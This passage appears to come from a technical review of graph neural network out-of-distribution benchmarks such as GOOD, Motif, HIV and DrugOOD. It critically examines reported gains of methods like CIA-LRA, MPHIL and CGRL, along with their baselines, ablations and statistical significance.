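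A larger search produces a better validation score even if all the settings are equally good. If validation scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of 20 settings will be about 0.56 points above the average, and the best of four about 0.31. The test score benefits only to the extent that it correlates with the validation score. This effect could explain some of the small differences on Arxiv but not a gain of nearly five points on Cora. Wang and colleagues also plot accuracy for many settings on the two Cora degree splits and report that most combinations beat the baselines there.

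A user may also lack validation data from a shifted distribution, which provide a little information about the shift when choosing a checkpoint. In the 2022 results for ERM, choosing the checkpoint with OOD instead of ID validation data raised OOD accuracy by between 0.16 and 1.62 points. The largest increase was on the Arxiv concept split by year, and it was far larger than the gain from any training method in the table above, none of which beat ERM by more than 0.13 points on that split.

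The choice of validation data can also reverse a ranking. On the Cora covariate split by word diversity, Mixup was 0.37 points above ERM with OOD validation, but 1.37 points below it with ID validation.

Gui and colleagues recommend OOD validation, because one cannot expect a model to handle a shift about which nothing is known. For a shift over time, this is often practical: one can hold back the most recent labelled papers for validation and hope that papers from the next few years will differ from them much as they differ from older papers. But if a correlation has yet to reverse, nobody has labelled examples of the reversal. Gui and colleagues report scores under both in-distribution and OOD validation, so readers can use whichever fits their situation.

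Standard deviations over three or ten runs on one split also understate the uncertainty, because they reflect the randomness of training but not the sampling of test papers. The Cora covariate split by word diversity has 3,454 OOD test papers. If one network is right and the other wrong on a tenth of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.54 points, and more if predictions for linked papers tend to be right or wrong together. The 1.2-point gain of CIA-LRA with the GCN is then a little over two standard errors, while its 4.8-point gain with the GAT is well outside the range of chance. On Arxiv by year, with 48,603 OOD test papers, the same assumption gives a standard error of only 0.14 points, so smaller differences are measurable, even if they are too small to matter in practice.

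### Claims from 2026

Lu and colleagues claim that CGRL, a newer method that adds a gate over several branches, consistently improves on strong baselines under several kinds of shift. Zhang and Dai claim the same for SCL-GNN, another newer method, which uses HSIC to look for spurious correlations. The earlier results suggest which comparisons would support the explanations given for these improvements.

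CGRL's loss includes a term that draws nodes of the same class together. This is CIA's alignment term without the requirement that the two nodes come from different environments. Since CIA and MatchDG gained about a point on Cora from aligning classes, an improvement over ERM would not by itself be evidence for CGRL's gate or the causal theory behind it. The relevant baseline is the same network with only the alignment term. Aligning all pairs can also lower accuracy. On the synthetic graph of Wang and colleagues, CIA's accuracy under concept shift was 35% when it aligned only neighbours, but 25%, the level of guessing, when it aligned every eligible pair. The term in CGRL that pushes different classes apart may prevent this collapse.

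SCL-GNN may train on data that ERM's loss does not use. Zhang and Dai describe its additional loss, which also covers unlabelled nodes, as fine-tuning on OOD samples. On a GOOD split, those nodes would include the OOD validation papers, so the network would train on the words and links of papers from a shifted distribution. Access to such data does not guarantee better results, since SRGNN had similar access in the 2022 benchmark and mostly did worse than ERM. But a fair test of the HSIC criterion would give the baseline the same unlabelled papers, for instance through self-training, in which the network learns from its own confident predictions.

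## Results on other graphs

GOOD also contains three node-level datasets that are not citation networks. Twitch is a friendship network of gamers, with the games they play as features, and the task is to predict whether a user streams mature content. WebKB consists of university web pages in five classes, connected by hyperlinks. Gui and colleagues made the synthetic dataset CBAS by attaching 80 house-shaped subgraphs to a random graph of 300 nodes and colouring the nodes. The task is to predict whether a node sits at the top, middle or bottom of a house or outside all of them.

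Twitch is split by language, WebKB by university and CBAS by colour. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN trained with ERM, with standard deviations over runs. The OOD scores use OOD validation.

| Split | OOD test nodes | ID test | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch, covariate | 6,297 | 70.66 ± 0.17 | 48.95 ± 3.19 |
| Twitch, concept | 7,925 | 80.29 ± 1.01 | 57.32 ± 0.18 |
| WebKB, covariate | 126 | 38.25 ± 0.68 | 14.29 ± 3.24 |
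| WebKB, concept | 109 | 65.00 ± 2.72 | 27.83 ± 0.76 |
| CBAS, covariate | 70 | 89.29 ± 3.16 | 76.00 ± 3.00 |
| CBAS, concept | 140 | 89.79 ± 1.18 | 82.36 ± 0.97 |

Two of these scores are below chance. Random guessing would get 50% on Twitch, which has two classes, and 20% on WebKB, which has five.

On the Twitch concept split, the choice of checkpoint mattered more than the training method. ERM scored 48.57% when the checkpoint was chosen on ID validation data and 57.32% when it was chosen on OOD validation data. The OOD-chosen checkpoint was worse on ID data (71.14% versus 80.29%), as one would expect if the best fit to the training data relied heavily on language. GroupDRO reached 60.27% and IRM 59.17%, and both leads over ERM are well outside the variation between runs. But both methods fell below ERM under covariate shift, where Mixup was best at 52.27%. No method gained more than 0.2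 points over ERM on both splits.

### Which gains on WebKB and CBAS survive the noise

In the 2022 benchmark, EERM beat ERM by 10.3 points on the WebKB covariate split, with 24.61 ± 4.86%. That amounts to 13 web pages. With ID validation the gain disappears: EERM scored 11.90% and ERM 11.64%. It also disappeared when Wang and colleagues re-ran the comparison with a GCN and their reduced version of EERM. Their results, over three runs, include these:

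| Split and network | ERM | Mixup | EERM | CaNet | CIA-LRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebKB, covariate, GAT | 31.48 ± 6.12 | 20.37 ± 11.38 | 33.33 ± 14.60 | 23.81 ± 15.16 | 38.62 ± 3.57 |
| WebKB, covariate, GCN | 16.14 ± 1.35 | 16.67 ± 1.12 | 16.21 ± 5.67 | 15.61 ± 5.51 | 19.84 ± 2.83 |
| WebKB, concept, GAT | 25.69 ± 1.30 | 38.53 ± 0.75 | 25.38 ± 4.26 | 24.77 ± 3.97 | 31.80 ± 1.88 |
| WebKB, concept, GCN | 27.52 ± 0.75 | 30.28 ± 1.50 | 28.04 ± 11.67 | 26.30 ± 0.43 | 36.70 ± 0.75 |
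| CBAS, covariate, GAT | 65.24 ± 2.69 | 63.33 ± 8.60 | 60.47 ± 4.10 | 68.09 ± 1.78 | 75.24 ± 1.78 |
| CBAS, covariate, GCN | 78.57 ± 2.02 | 70.00 ± 5.34 | 40.48 ± 9.78 | 80.95 ± 0.67 | 82.86 ± 1.17 |
| CBAS, concept, GAT | 74.52 ± 1.87 | 73.33 ± 1.47 | 60.95 ± 3.56 | 75.95 ± 3.41 | 78.34 ± 3.51 |
| CBAS, concept, GCN | 82.14 ± 1.17 | 65.48 ± 0.67 | 61.43 ± 1.17 | 85.24 ± 3.32 | 94.53 ± 0.33 |

The results on the covariate split of WebKB support hardly any ranking of the methods. With the GAT, CIA-LRA leads ERM by 7.1 points, which is less than two standard errors. Replacing the GCN with a GAT raised ERM's score by 15.3 points, more than any method improved on ERM with either network.

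Two findings are more consistent under concept shift. CIA-LRA beat ERM with both networks, and Mixup beat ERM in all three published comparisons, by 3.4 points in 2022 and by 12.8 and 2.8 points in the re-run. Whether CIA-LRA or Mixup scored higher depends on the network.

The small test set is a problem even here. CIA-LRA's gain of 9.2 points with the GCN varies little between runs, but it amounts to ten of the 109 web pages in the test set. If exactly one of the two networks is right on a quarter of those pages, the standard error from sampling pages is about 4.7 points, so the gain is about two standard errors.

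On CBAS, CIA-LRA beat ERM in all four comparisons. Under covariate shift, it gained 10.0 and 4.3 points, or seven and three nodes. Its clearest gain was 12.4 points, about 17 of 140 nodes, with the GCN under concept shift. IRM and VREx stayed within 1.5 points of ERM in all four comparisons, even though colour is a simple artificial feature and both methods had environment labels.

### Whole-graph benchmarks

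Most separation methods were developed for whole-graph classification, where the usual synthetic test is Motif. Each Motif graph joins a base graph to one of three small motifs, and the motif alone determines the label. In the covariate split by base, the training graphs have wheels, trees or ladders as bases and the test graphs have paths. A second split changes the size of the base graph. CMNIST contains coloured graphs made from images of handwritten digits, and the test graphs have a new colour.

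Two molecular benchmarks use real attributes. HIV, the inhibition dataset from the iMoLD and DEROG tests, has splits by scaffold and by number of atoms. DrugOOD, a drug discovery benchmark, uses two measures of a molecule's activity, IC50 and EC50, and has splits by scaffold, size and assay (the laboratory test that produced the measurement). Both benchmarks use ROC-AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive molecule above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.

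Shen, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization*, compared 17 methods on these datasets, including ERM and their own method, MPHIL. All the GOOD splits in their comparison are covariate splits. The table has a selection, averaged over five runs:

| Split | ERM | IRM | GALA | EQuAD | MPHIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, base | 60.93 | 64.94 | 72.97 | 75.46 | 76.23 |
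| Motif, size | 46.63 | 54.52 | 60.82 | 55.10 | 58.43 |
| Coloured digits | 26.64 | 29.63 | 40.62 | 40.29 | 41.29 |
| HIV, scaffold | 69.55 | 70.17 | 71.22 | 71.49 | 73.94 |
| HIV, size | 59.19 | 59.94 | 65.29 | 64.09 | 66.84 |
| IC50, assay | 70.61 | 71.15 | 70.58 | 71.57 | 72.96 |
| IC50, scaffold | 67.54 | 67.22 | 66.35 | 67.74 | 68.62 |
| IC50, size | 66.10 | 67.58 | 66.54 | 67.54 | 68.06 |
| EC50, assay | 65.27 | 67.77 | 77.24 | 77.64 | 78.08 |
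| EC50, scaffold | 65.02 | 63.86 | 66.98 | 65.73 | 68.34 |
| EC50, size | 65.17 | 59.19 | 63.71 | 64.39 | 68.11 |

MPHIL came first on nine of the 11 splits. Its lead over the runner-up is 2.7 standard errors on HIV by size, about two on EC50 by scaffold and by size, and 1.5 or less on the other six. On Motif by base, for instance, MPHIL is 0.8 points ahead of EQuAD, and both have standard deviations above four points.

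The published tables also contain mistakes. On HIV by scaffold, MPHIL scores 74.69 in the main comparison but 73.94 in the detailed results, and on EC50 by scaffold it scores 68.94 and 68.34. The table above uses the detailed results. GALA appears twice in the detailed results for GOOD, and the HIV scores in its first row match those of another method, CAL. Small differences in this comparison are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

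### What MPHIL adds to the gate

MPHIL uses the same kind of coordinate gate as iMoLD, pools the gated node vectors into one vector per graph, and rescales that vector to length one. Each class has several prototypes, which are vectors updated by a moving average of the training graphs assigned to them. MPHIL predicts the class whose prototype best matches the graph's vector. One loss pulls each graph towards the prototypes of its own class and away from the others, and a second pushes the prototypes of different classes apart.

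Shen and colleagues start from an objective that minimises the information the representation holds about the environment. Since the environment is unknown, they drop the term that contains it and minimise a lower bound on the original objective, which can fall while the objective itself stays the same. The remaining losses make classes compact and well separated, much like the alignment term in CGRL, and none of them involves a change of environment.

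Their ablation gives some idea of how much the gate contributes. When they replaced the gated representation with the plain encoder, accuracy on the coloured digits fell from 41.29% to 34.86%. That is still 8.2 points above ERM, so more than half of the gain over ERM remained without the gate. On HIV by scaffold and IC50 by size, the same change lowered the scores by 8.0 and 4.3 points, leaving both below ERM.

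Another variant, with one prototype per class, performed worse than ERM on all three datasets. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that a class needs several prototypes, but this variant isn't a fair test. The numerator of the separation loss adds up similarities between different prototypes of the same class, so with only one prototype, the published formula takes the logarithm of zero.

### The ERM baseline differs between papers

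In this comparison, ERM scores 60.93 ± 2.11% on Motif by base over five runs, while Gui and colleagues (2022) obtained 68.66 ± 3.43% on the same covariate split over ten runs. The difference of 7.7 points is more than five standard errors, so random seeds are unlikely to explain it.

The dataset doesn't seem to explain the difference in scores, since both papers have 18,000 training graphs and 3,000 test graphs and describe the same bases and motifs. The choice of checkpoint doesn't explain it either, since the 2022 score was 69.97% with ID validation.

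For Motif, Gui and colleagues used a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a common GNN for whole graphs, with three layers of width 300, while Shen and colleagues used a GIN with four layers of width 128. On HIV, where both papers used three layers of width 300, their ERM scores are nearly the same, at 69.58 and 69.55 by scaffold and 59.94 and 59.19 by size. This suggests that the network explains the difference in their Motif scores, though a different learning rate could have the same effect. Shen and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.01 for their own method on Motif, compared with 0.001 in the 2022 benchmark, and do not list one for ERM. Running ERM with both networks at both rates would separate the two effects.

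How successful the field appears depends heavily on the baseline. Of the 14 other methods with a score on Motif by base, 13 beat ERM in the 2025 comparison, but only four of them (IGM, GALA, EQuAD and MPHIL) exceed the ERM score from 2022. Measured against that 2022 score, CIGA and CAL would go from about seven points above ERM to slightly below it, and MPHIL's gain would shrink from 15.3 points to 7.6. Subtracting scores across papers is not a fair measure of any method, since the methods might also improve with the larger network. But if a different network can move ERM by half of the best claimed gain, researchers should tune the baseline's network as carefully as their own method.

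The ranking of the methods also changes. On Motif by size, IRM was 0.3 points behind ERM in 2022 and 7.9 points ahead in 2025, because ERM scored lower and IRM scored higher in the later comparison.

On HIV by scaffold, Xu and colleagues give ERM a score of 72.0, which is 2.4 points higher than in the other two papers. That difference is almost as large as iMoLD's entire gain over ERM on this split, which is 2.5 points in the comparison by Shen and colleagues. DEROG scores 76.9, which is 4.9 points above ERM in its own paper. Measuring it against the ERM score from Shen and colleagues would inflate the gain to more than seven points.

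Yao and colleagues state that LIRS surpasses the second-best method by as much as 25.50%, in experiments with 17 baselines on synthetic and real-world data. This is the largest margin over the strongest competitor, not an average gain over ERM. In the abstract, they do not name the dataset or specify whether the percentage is relative. If the second-best method scored 50%, a relative improvement of 25.5% would be 12.75 percentage points.

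On the synthetic graphs with three invariant subgraphs, LIRS had the highest accuracy at every strength of the spurious correlation, and its accuracy fell less than the other methods' as the correlation grew stronger. All the accuracies in that test lie between roughly 45% and 63%, so the 25.50% can't be a lead in percentage points there.

### Failures

DIR, a 2022 method, selects a part of each graph as the reason for its label and recombines it with the remaining parts of other graphs. It did badly on ZINC, where the task is to predict a molecule's solubility as a number. Its mean absolute error was 0.548 under covariate shift by size, compared with 0.243 for ERM, and 0.649 under covariate shift by scaffold, compared with 0.200. Gui and colleagues attribute this to regression needing more delicate training. Another likely reason is that solubility depends on the whole molecule, so selecting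 a part discards information needed to predict it. DIR's errors were also larger than ERM's on in-distribution data, so the shift isn't the main cause.

IRM and VREx, which keep the whole molecule, had no such problem. Their errors on the size split were 0.240 and 0.238, slightly lower than ERM's.

On other datasets, separation methods and general OOD methods both had failures:

- DisC, which trains its classifier on swapped spurious branches, scored 58.85 on HIV by scaffold and 49.33 on HIV by size in the 2025 comparison, about ten points below ERM on each.
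- IRM lost 6.0 points to ERM on EC50 by size, with standard deviations below one point. Deep Coral, which makes the covariances of features similar across environments, lost 6.7.
- EERM scored 52.86 ± 13.75% on the CBAS covariate split in 2022, which is 23 points below ERM.
- DIR fell below ERM on both base splits of Motif in 2022. Under covariate shift its standard deviation was 15.69 points, so its success depended heavily on the random seed.

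### Planted pieces and real attributes

Gains tend to be larger on synthetic data. In the 2025 comparison, GALA, EQuAD and MPHIL each beat ERM by 12 to 14 points on average across the two Motif splits and the coloured digits. On the two HIV splits, their average gains were 3.9, 3.4 and 6.0 points, respectively.

A plausible reason is that a Motif graph consists of two pieces, and a network can delete the base without losing any information about the label. This is the fully informative case, and an edge gate or a subgraph selector can delete the base directly. A molecule's size, by contrast, is not a piece that can be deleted, because every atom counts towards it, including the atoms that determine the label. A scaffold is a piece, but it may affect whether the drug works, so removing it can reduce accuracy.

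However, part of the difference comes from how much accuracy there was to recover. From ID to OOD data, ERM falls by about 51 points on the coloured digits and about 13 on HIV split by scaffold. The next table shows each method's gain over ERM as a percentage of this drop, using the ID scores from 2022 and the OOD scores from 2025. The percentages are rough because the networks differ.

| Split | Drop for ERM | GALA | EQuAD | MPHIL |
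|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, base | 31.7 points | 38% | 46% | 48% |
| Motif, size | 45.7 points | 31% | 19% | 26% |
| Coloured digits | 51.3 points | 27% | 27% | 29% |
| HIV, scaffold | 13.2 points | 13% | 15% | 33% |
| HIV, size | 24.5 points | 25% | 20% | 31% |

GALA and EQuAD still do better on synthetic data, but by less than a factor of two on average. For MPHIL, the advantage almost disappears.

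Several results also don't fit the explanation about removable pieces. A digit's colour is in the features of its nodes, so no subgraph contains the colour alone, yet the gains on the coloured digits are about as large as on Motif. CIA-LRA gained an average of 6.5 points on WebKB, where the split follows a real attribute, and 7.6 on CBAS, although the noise on WebKB makes the comparison weak.

EC50 by assay is a larger exception. The assay is not part of the molecule, but MPHIL gained 12.8 points and every other method except DisC also beat ERM. Deep Coral, which doesn't split the representation, gained 6.8 points, so at least some of the improvement doesn't require separation. The small training set may help explain these gains. This split has 4,978 training molecules, while IC50 by assay has 34,953 and its largest gain was 2.4 points. But the other two EC50 splits are about as small, and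 no method gained more than 3.4 points on them.

The concept split of HIV by size is the most informative exception, because DIR did well there after failing on Motif. DIR scored 72.61 and ERM scored 63.26. With ID validation the scores were 68.33 and 44.75, so ERM ranked molecules worse than chance. ERM's ID score rose from 80.86 without a shift to 88.05 on this split, which suggests that it learned to use size. DIR's ID score was about 79 in both cases, so it apparently made little use of size.

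Size is a real attribute, but the concept split strengthens its correlation with the label. A large gain is therefore possible when a misleading correlation is strong, even if the spurious feature isn't a removable piece of the graph. The DrugOOD splits are based on the attributes themselves, without an inserted correlation, so they are closer to ordinary use. On the three IC50 splits, which have the most training data, the best method beat ERM by 1.6 to 2.4 points.

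## Tests of whether the learned parts are invariant and spurious

A method that splits the representation can beat ERM on shifted data even if both branches hold the same signals, because its modules add parameters, its penalties regularise the network, and its developers usually tune more settings than ERM has. An appendix by Wang and colleagues shows roughly how much one ordinary design choice can change results. They varied the number of layers in a plain GCN on the citation networks in GOOD. The table compares the best depth with the usual three layers and with CIA-LRA, which also uses three.

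| Split | ERM, three layers | ERM, best depth | CIA-LRA, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, degree, covariate | 55.78 | 59.04 (one layer) | 58.40 |
| Cora, degree, concept | 60.24 | 62.88 (one layer) | 63.71 |
| Arxiv, degree, covariate | 58.92 | 60.18 (four layers) | 59.85 |
| Arxiv, degree, concept | 62.92 | 65.41 (four layers) | 64.34 |

On three of the four splits, changing the depth of the ERM model improved the test score more than CIA-LRA did. Choosing the depth by test score favors ERM, and CIA-LRA might also improve at another depth. But ERM has no mechanism for separating invariant from spurious features, so gains of this size don't require one.

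### Four direct tests

A more direct test trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the environment from the output of the frozen invariant branch. Success suggests that the branch contains information about the environment, which isn't always a fault. If machine-learning papers make up 40% of an older period and 60% of a recent one, a paper's topic alone identifies its period 60% of the time, so a probe could do the same with a perfectly invariant branch.

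A spurious feature can also pass this test. Suppose half the papers are heavily cited in both periods, but the citation count indicates the right subject for 90% of papers in one period and 10% in the other. The count alone then gives no information about the period. A better test uses the definition of an invariant feature, which requires that the environment not help to predict the label once the branch is known, or $I(Y; E \mid z^{inv}) = 0$. The citation count fails this second test. A topic that determines the label passes it, even if the mix of topics changes. A branch that carries no information can also pass if class frequencies are stable, so one also has to measure how well the branch predicts the label.

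Another test trains a probe to predict the label from the spurious branch in one environment and scores it in the others, where the score should change. If the probe does no better than guessing anywhere, the branch may be empty, and if it does well everywhere, the branch contains a stable signal. Cross-entropy is a better measure than accuracy here, because accuracy can stay the same when the branch mixes stable and unstable signals. Suppose the branch contains vocabulary that is right for 90% of papers in both environments and a citation count that is right for 80% in one and 20% in the other, with independent errors. The best rule from the first environment follows the vocabulary whenever the two disagree, so its accuracy is 90% in both environments, but its cross-entropy rises from 0.36 to 0.84 bits.

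The results of both tests depend on the choice of probe and on which environments were recorded. A linear probe can miss a feature that is encoded non-linearly. If a correlation holds in every recorded environment, no probe can detect that it will break in a new one.

An intervention avoids some of these problems. One changes a known spurious feature, keeps everything else fixed, and measures how much each branch's output changes. Only the spurious branch's output should change. This works even if the spurious and invariant features are correlated in the data, because the intervention changes only the spurious one. It requires a feature that can be changed separately, which is harder to do with links than with words. For example, adding citations to a paper also changes the average over its neighbours, unless the new neighbours resemble the existing ones. If a paper has six database neighbours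 and four machine-learning neighbours, adding six more of the first kind and four more of the second would double the count and leave the average roughly unchanged.

For methods that select edges or features, one can compare the learned mask with the true invariant part. Suppose 20 of a graph's 100 edges are invariant and the mask keeps 50 edges, including all 20. It keeps 100% of the invariant edges, but only 40% of the edges it keeps are invariant. Both percentages are necessary, since a mask that keeps every edge also keeps all the invariant ones. Nobody knows the true mask for a real citation network, so this test is mostly limited to synthetic graphs. Even a correct mask may not remove the spurious signal if it is applied to node vectors after message passing, when they already contain information from other nodes.

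### EERM and planted features

Wu and colleagues tested EERM, which trains on graphs with edited links, by planting spurious features in Cora and Amazon-Photo. The latter is a network of 7,650 products, with links between products that customers often buy together. They generated the data as follows:

1. A GNN with random weights processed the original features $X_1$ and the links. Its largest output for each node became the node's label, out of ten classes.
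2. Another random GNN took these labels and an environment number as input and produced spurious features $X_2$.
3. The network under test received both sets of features, $[X_1, X_2]$.

Each graph had ten versions, one generated from each of ten environment numbers. One version was used for training, one for validation and eight for testing. EERM had higher test accuracy than ERM on both datasets.

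Wu and colleagues then removed $X_2$ from the input of the trained networks and measured accuracy on the training graph. ERM's accuracy fell much more than EERM's. They show the difference in charts but don't give its size in the text. The same happened when they used other types of GNN to generate the data. They conclude that ERM exploits the spurious features and that EERM relies on them less, though they don't expect EERM to ignore them completely.

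This is good evidence about which inputs the predictions depend on, but removing an input can change predictions even when the network doesn't use that input to tell papers apart. Suppose a network's score for machine learning is $v + 0.5a - 2.5$, where the vocabulary $v$ is +1 or −1 and $a$ equals 5 for every training paper. The score on those papers is just $v$. Setting $a$ to zero lowers every score by 2.5, so the network classifies every paper as a database paper. Replacing $X_2$ with the version from another environment would be a cleaner test, and the ten graphs already contain the necessary features.

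The planted shift may also be milder than a reversed correlation. The environment number is the same for every node in a graph, so in a linear GNN it would add an offset to the spurious features without changing how they depend on the labels. The non-linear GNNs in the experiment can also change that relation, but how much depends on their random weights.

In these data, unlike in Wu and colleagues' linear example, $X_1$ and the links determine the label completely, so $X_2$ adds no information once a network has learned the rule. ERM presumably uses $X_2$ because it is easier to learn from. The experiment therefore doesn't show how EERM behaves when the spurious feature carries information that the invariant ones lack. EERM also has a single representation, so the result concerns its reliance on $X_2$ and doesn't test whether a two-branch model can separate invariant from spurious features.

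### CIA and the collapse of the invariant part

Wang and colleagues built a random graph with four classes and four features per node, two invariant and two spurious. The invariant features have variance one and are centred on (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) or (1, −1), depending on the class. Under concept shift, the spurious features are centred on the same four points multiplied by three, but each class moves to the next corner of the square in the second training environment and moves one corner further in the test environment. Under covariate shift, the spurious features don't depend on the class, and they are centred on (2, 2) and (4, 4) in the training environments and on (6, 6) in the test environment.

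The network is a one-layer GCN, so one can trace each feature's contribution. The part of its output that comes from the first two rows of the weight matrix is the invariant representation, and the part from the last two is the spurious one. Wang and colleagues tracked the norm of the spurious part and the variance of the invariant part within each class.

CIA, which aligns nodes of the same class across environments, removed most of the spurious part. But with an alignment weight of 0.5, the invariant part collapsed as well, and accuracy fell to chance level (25%) after about 50 epochs. The variance of the invariant part at epoch 50 was 0.061 with a weight of 0.05, 0.039 with 0.1 and 0.011 with 0.5. CIA-LRA, which aligns fewer pairs, avoided the collapse with a weight of 0.5.

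An accuracy of 25% suggests lost information rather than reliance on the spurious features. Under concept shift, the class in each corner at test time never occupied that corner in training. A classifier that used only a node's own spurious features would therefore almost always be wrong, which is much worse than guessing.

A smaller spurious norm isn't evidence of separation if the whole representation has shrunk. Dividing all the weights by ten divides the spurious norm by ten and the invariant variance by 100, but a classifier can undo this by rescaling. Low variance within a class is what alignment is meant to produce, and it does harm only if the classes also move closer together. The distance between class means, relative to the spread within classes, would therefore be a better measure of collapse.

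In a summary table, Wang and colleagues give these accuracies on the synthetic data, without specifying the type of shift:

| ERM | IRM | VREx | CIA | CIA-LRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.6% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 37.0% | 39.1% |

CIA's 37.0% presumably comes from a smaller alignment weight. CIA-LRA's 39.1% may be close to the best a GCN can do, even though a node's own invariant features are enough to classify 71% of nodes correctly. A GCN also averages over neighbours, and if links are unrelated to class and every node has four neighbours, the best possible accuracy from the averaged invariant features is about 40%. With fewer neighbours, the limit would be higher and CIA-LRA would be missing more of the invariant signal. Training a GCN on the invariant features alone would show how high the limit is.

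### Info-Jitter

Lu and colleagues look for entanglement in the course of training. At each epoch $t$, they estimate the mutual information $MI_t$ between the representations of all nodes and their labels. They call its oscillation under distribution shift Info-Jitter and measure it with

$$\text{Jitter} = \sum_{t=t_0+1}^{T} |MI_t - MI_{t-1}|$$

from epoch $t_0 = 100$ to epoch $T = 500$. A second score, TailMI, is the average of $MI_t$ over the same period. It is there because a network that learns nothing also has low Jitter. The results on Cora with a GCN include these, next to accuracy on the shifted data:

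| Method | Jitter | TailMI | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.21 | 2.47 | 74.30% |
| Mixup | 0.85 | 1.76 | 92.77% |
| SRGNN | 1.07 | 2.47 | 81.91% |
| CaNet | 0.43 | 2.54 | 96.12% |
| CIA-LRA | 1.20 | 1.22 | 97.43% |
| CGRL | 0.40 | 2.62 | 99.14% |

CGRL, the paper's own method, has the lowest Jitter and the highest TailMI. Among the other methods in the table, these scores don't correlate well with accuracy. SRGNN has less Jitter than CIA-LRA and twice the TailMI, but its accuracy is 15.5 points lower.

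The estimates themselves are also doubtful. The definition of the scores does not specify the estimator, and estimating information from vectors with 128 coordinates is difficult. The labels of Cora's 2,708 papers have an entropy of about 2.64 bits. By Fano's inequality, which relates a classifier's error rate to the information it receives, a representation that allows 97.43% accuracy must carry at least 2.4 bits about the label. The estimate for CIA-LRA is 1.22. Unless its representation was much worse during most of training than at the selected checkpoint, the estimate omits about half the information.

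Small errors also add up, because Jitter sums 400 absolute changes. Independent errors in the estimate at each epoch, with a standard deviation of only 0.005 bits, would give a score of about 2.26, as large as ERM's, even if the representation never changed.

Real oscillation can have causes other than spurious features. Larger training steps, for example, change the representation more from one epoch to the next. With a GCN, CGRL's Jitter was 0.40 and 0.44 on the two datasets where its learning rate was 0.001, and between 1.40 and 5.77 on the three where it was 0.01, although the datasets also differ in other ways. Lu and colleagues suggest that random sampling in the loss may also raise CGRL's Jitter on large graphs.

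They also compare training and shifted data directly. For a GCN and a GAT, the mutual information was lower and fluctuated more on the shifted data, while for CGRL the two curves stayed close. They take the baselines' gap as evidence that those models rely on spurious correlations. They may be right, but papers with few links are harder to classify, and more of them probably lie near a class boundary, where a small change in the weights alters the prediction. These effects would produce the same pattern without spurious features.

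A smooth curve also doesn't rule out a spurious feature. If there were two equally common subjects, and a network settled early on a citation count that predicted the subject correctly for 80% of papers, the network would have a constant 0.28 bits of information about the label and no Jitter. Info-Jitter may be a useful sign of unstable training, but it is weak evidence about entanglement. Lu and colleagues generated synthetic features in this experiment's Cora data to create the shift, so they could test the representation for those features directly.

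### Removing only the separation penalty

An ablation is more informative if it removes the separation penalty and leaves everything else unchanged. The nearest equivalent for CGRL removes the loss that pushes different classes apart. Lu and colleagues give these scores over five runs, with accuracy for the citation networks and ROC-AUC for Twitch:

| Shifted data | Full CGRL | Without class separation | Without class compactness |
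|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 99.14 ± 0.16 | 97.57 ± 0.21 | 96.64 ± 0.23 |
| Citeseer | 97.96 ± 0.23 | 95.40 ± 0.18 | 94.14 ± 0.21 |
| Pubmed | 96.90 ± 0.44 | 92.47 ± 0.31 | 90.81 ± 0.59 |
| Arxiv, 2018–2020 | 59.45 ± 0.82 | 57.37 ± 0.98 | 56.12 ± 1.02 |
| Twitch, Spanish | 68.02 ± 0.29 | 67.05 ± 0.32 | 66.89 ± 0.18 |

Every drop is more than three standard errors, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain them. But neither loss penalises overlap between an invariant and a spurious branch. The ablation is evidence that well-separated classes help, which could be true even if the model doesn't separate invariant from spurious features. On Cora, removing the reconstruction loss caused a much larger drop of 7.4 points.

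One row of the same ablation is hard to explain. CGRL still scored 70.34% on Cora without the prediction loss, although none of the remaining losses, as published, trains the final classifier. An untrained classifier would score close to chance on seven classes. Perhaps a classifier was fitted afterwards, but the published description doesn't include this step.

For iMoLD, the closest ablation is the one described earlier, which removes $\mathcal{L}_{inv}$. With ten runs per version, a drop of one standard deviation is about 2.2 standard errors of the difference, so the larger drops in that ablation are probably real. LIRS was also less accurate without its within-class loss.

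In principle, EQuAD and SCL-GNN need no separate ablation, because a comparison with ERM already measures the effect of the whole correction, provided that both versions use the same architecture, data and amount of tuning. EQuAD's final network is trained from scratch, and without the added loss it is an ordinary GNN trained on the labels. SCL-GNN is also an ordinary GNN without its HSIC criterion and the module that applies it.

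Even a clean ablation shows only that the penalty helps, which it could do by regularising the network rather than by separating invariant from spurious features. A useful control would keep the penalty but compute it with the wrong target, for instance by giving each paper the spurious branch of another paper chosen at random. If accuracy improved just as much, separation would not be the reason. CIA-LRA's ablation with a reversed weight comes close to this control, and it kept more than a third of the gain over ERM.

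### Retraining only the last layer

A separation method may also get credit for features that ordinary training had already learned. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied this with images and text. They trained a network with ERM, froze everything except the final linear layer, and refitted that layer on a small set of examples without the spurious correlation. This procedure could match much more complicated methods.

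The linear model of Wu and colleagues shows why refitting on a frozen representation can work. With $\sigma = 1$, ERM gives the venue a weight of 2/3 and the citation index a weight of 1/3. If the representation holds the two in separate coordinates, refitting on papers whose citation index is unrelated to both venue and label gives weights of 1 and 0. If an earlier layer has merged them into one number, $\frac{2}{3}x^1 + \frac{1}{3}x^2$, refitting can only rescale the mixture.

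Refitting a GCN's last weight matrix keeps the sums over neighbours, so it can't correct a wrong aggregation distance or recover signals that earlier layers have mixed irreversibly. In Wang and colleagues' synthetic test, the GCN has only one layer, so retraining that layer with randomly shuffled spurious features would estimate the best accuracy this GCN can reach.

The main practical difficulty is getting enough balanced examples. In the earlier set of 100 papers, where citation count and subject mostly agree, only 20 papers can form a balanced set, with five for each combination of citation count and subject. A final layer with 128 inputs and GOOD-Cora's 70 classes contains 8,960 weights, so retraining it would require far more examples or strong regularisation. Retraining also requires knowing the spurious feature or having labelled papers from the new environment.

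For a fair comparison, ERM and the separation method should get the same retraining on the same papers. If the separation method still outperforms ERM, it has probably changed which features the network encodes. If it no longer does, it had mainly changed how the classifier weighted features that ERM also learned.
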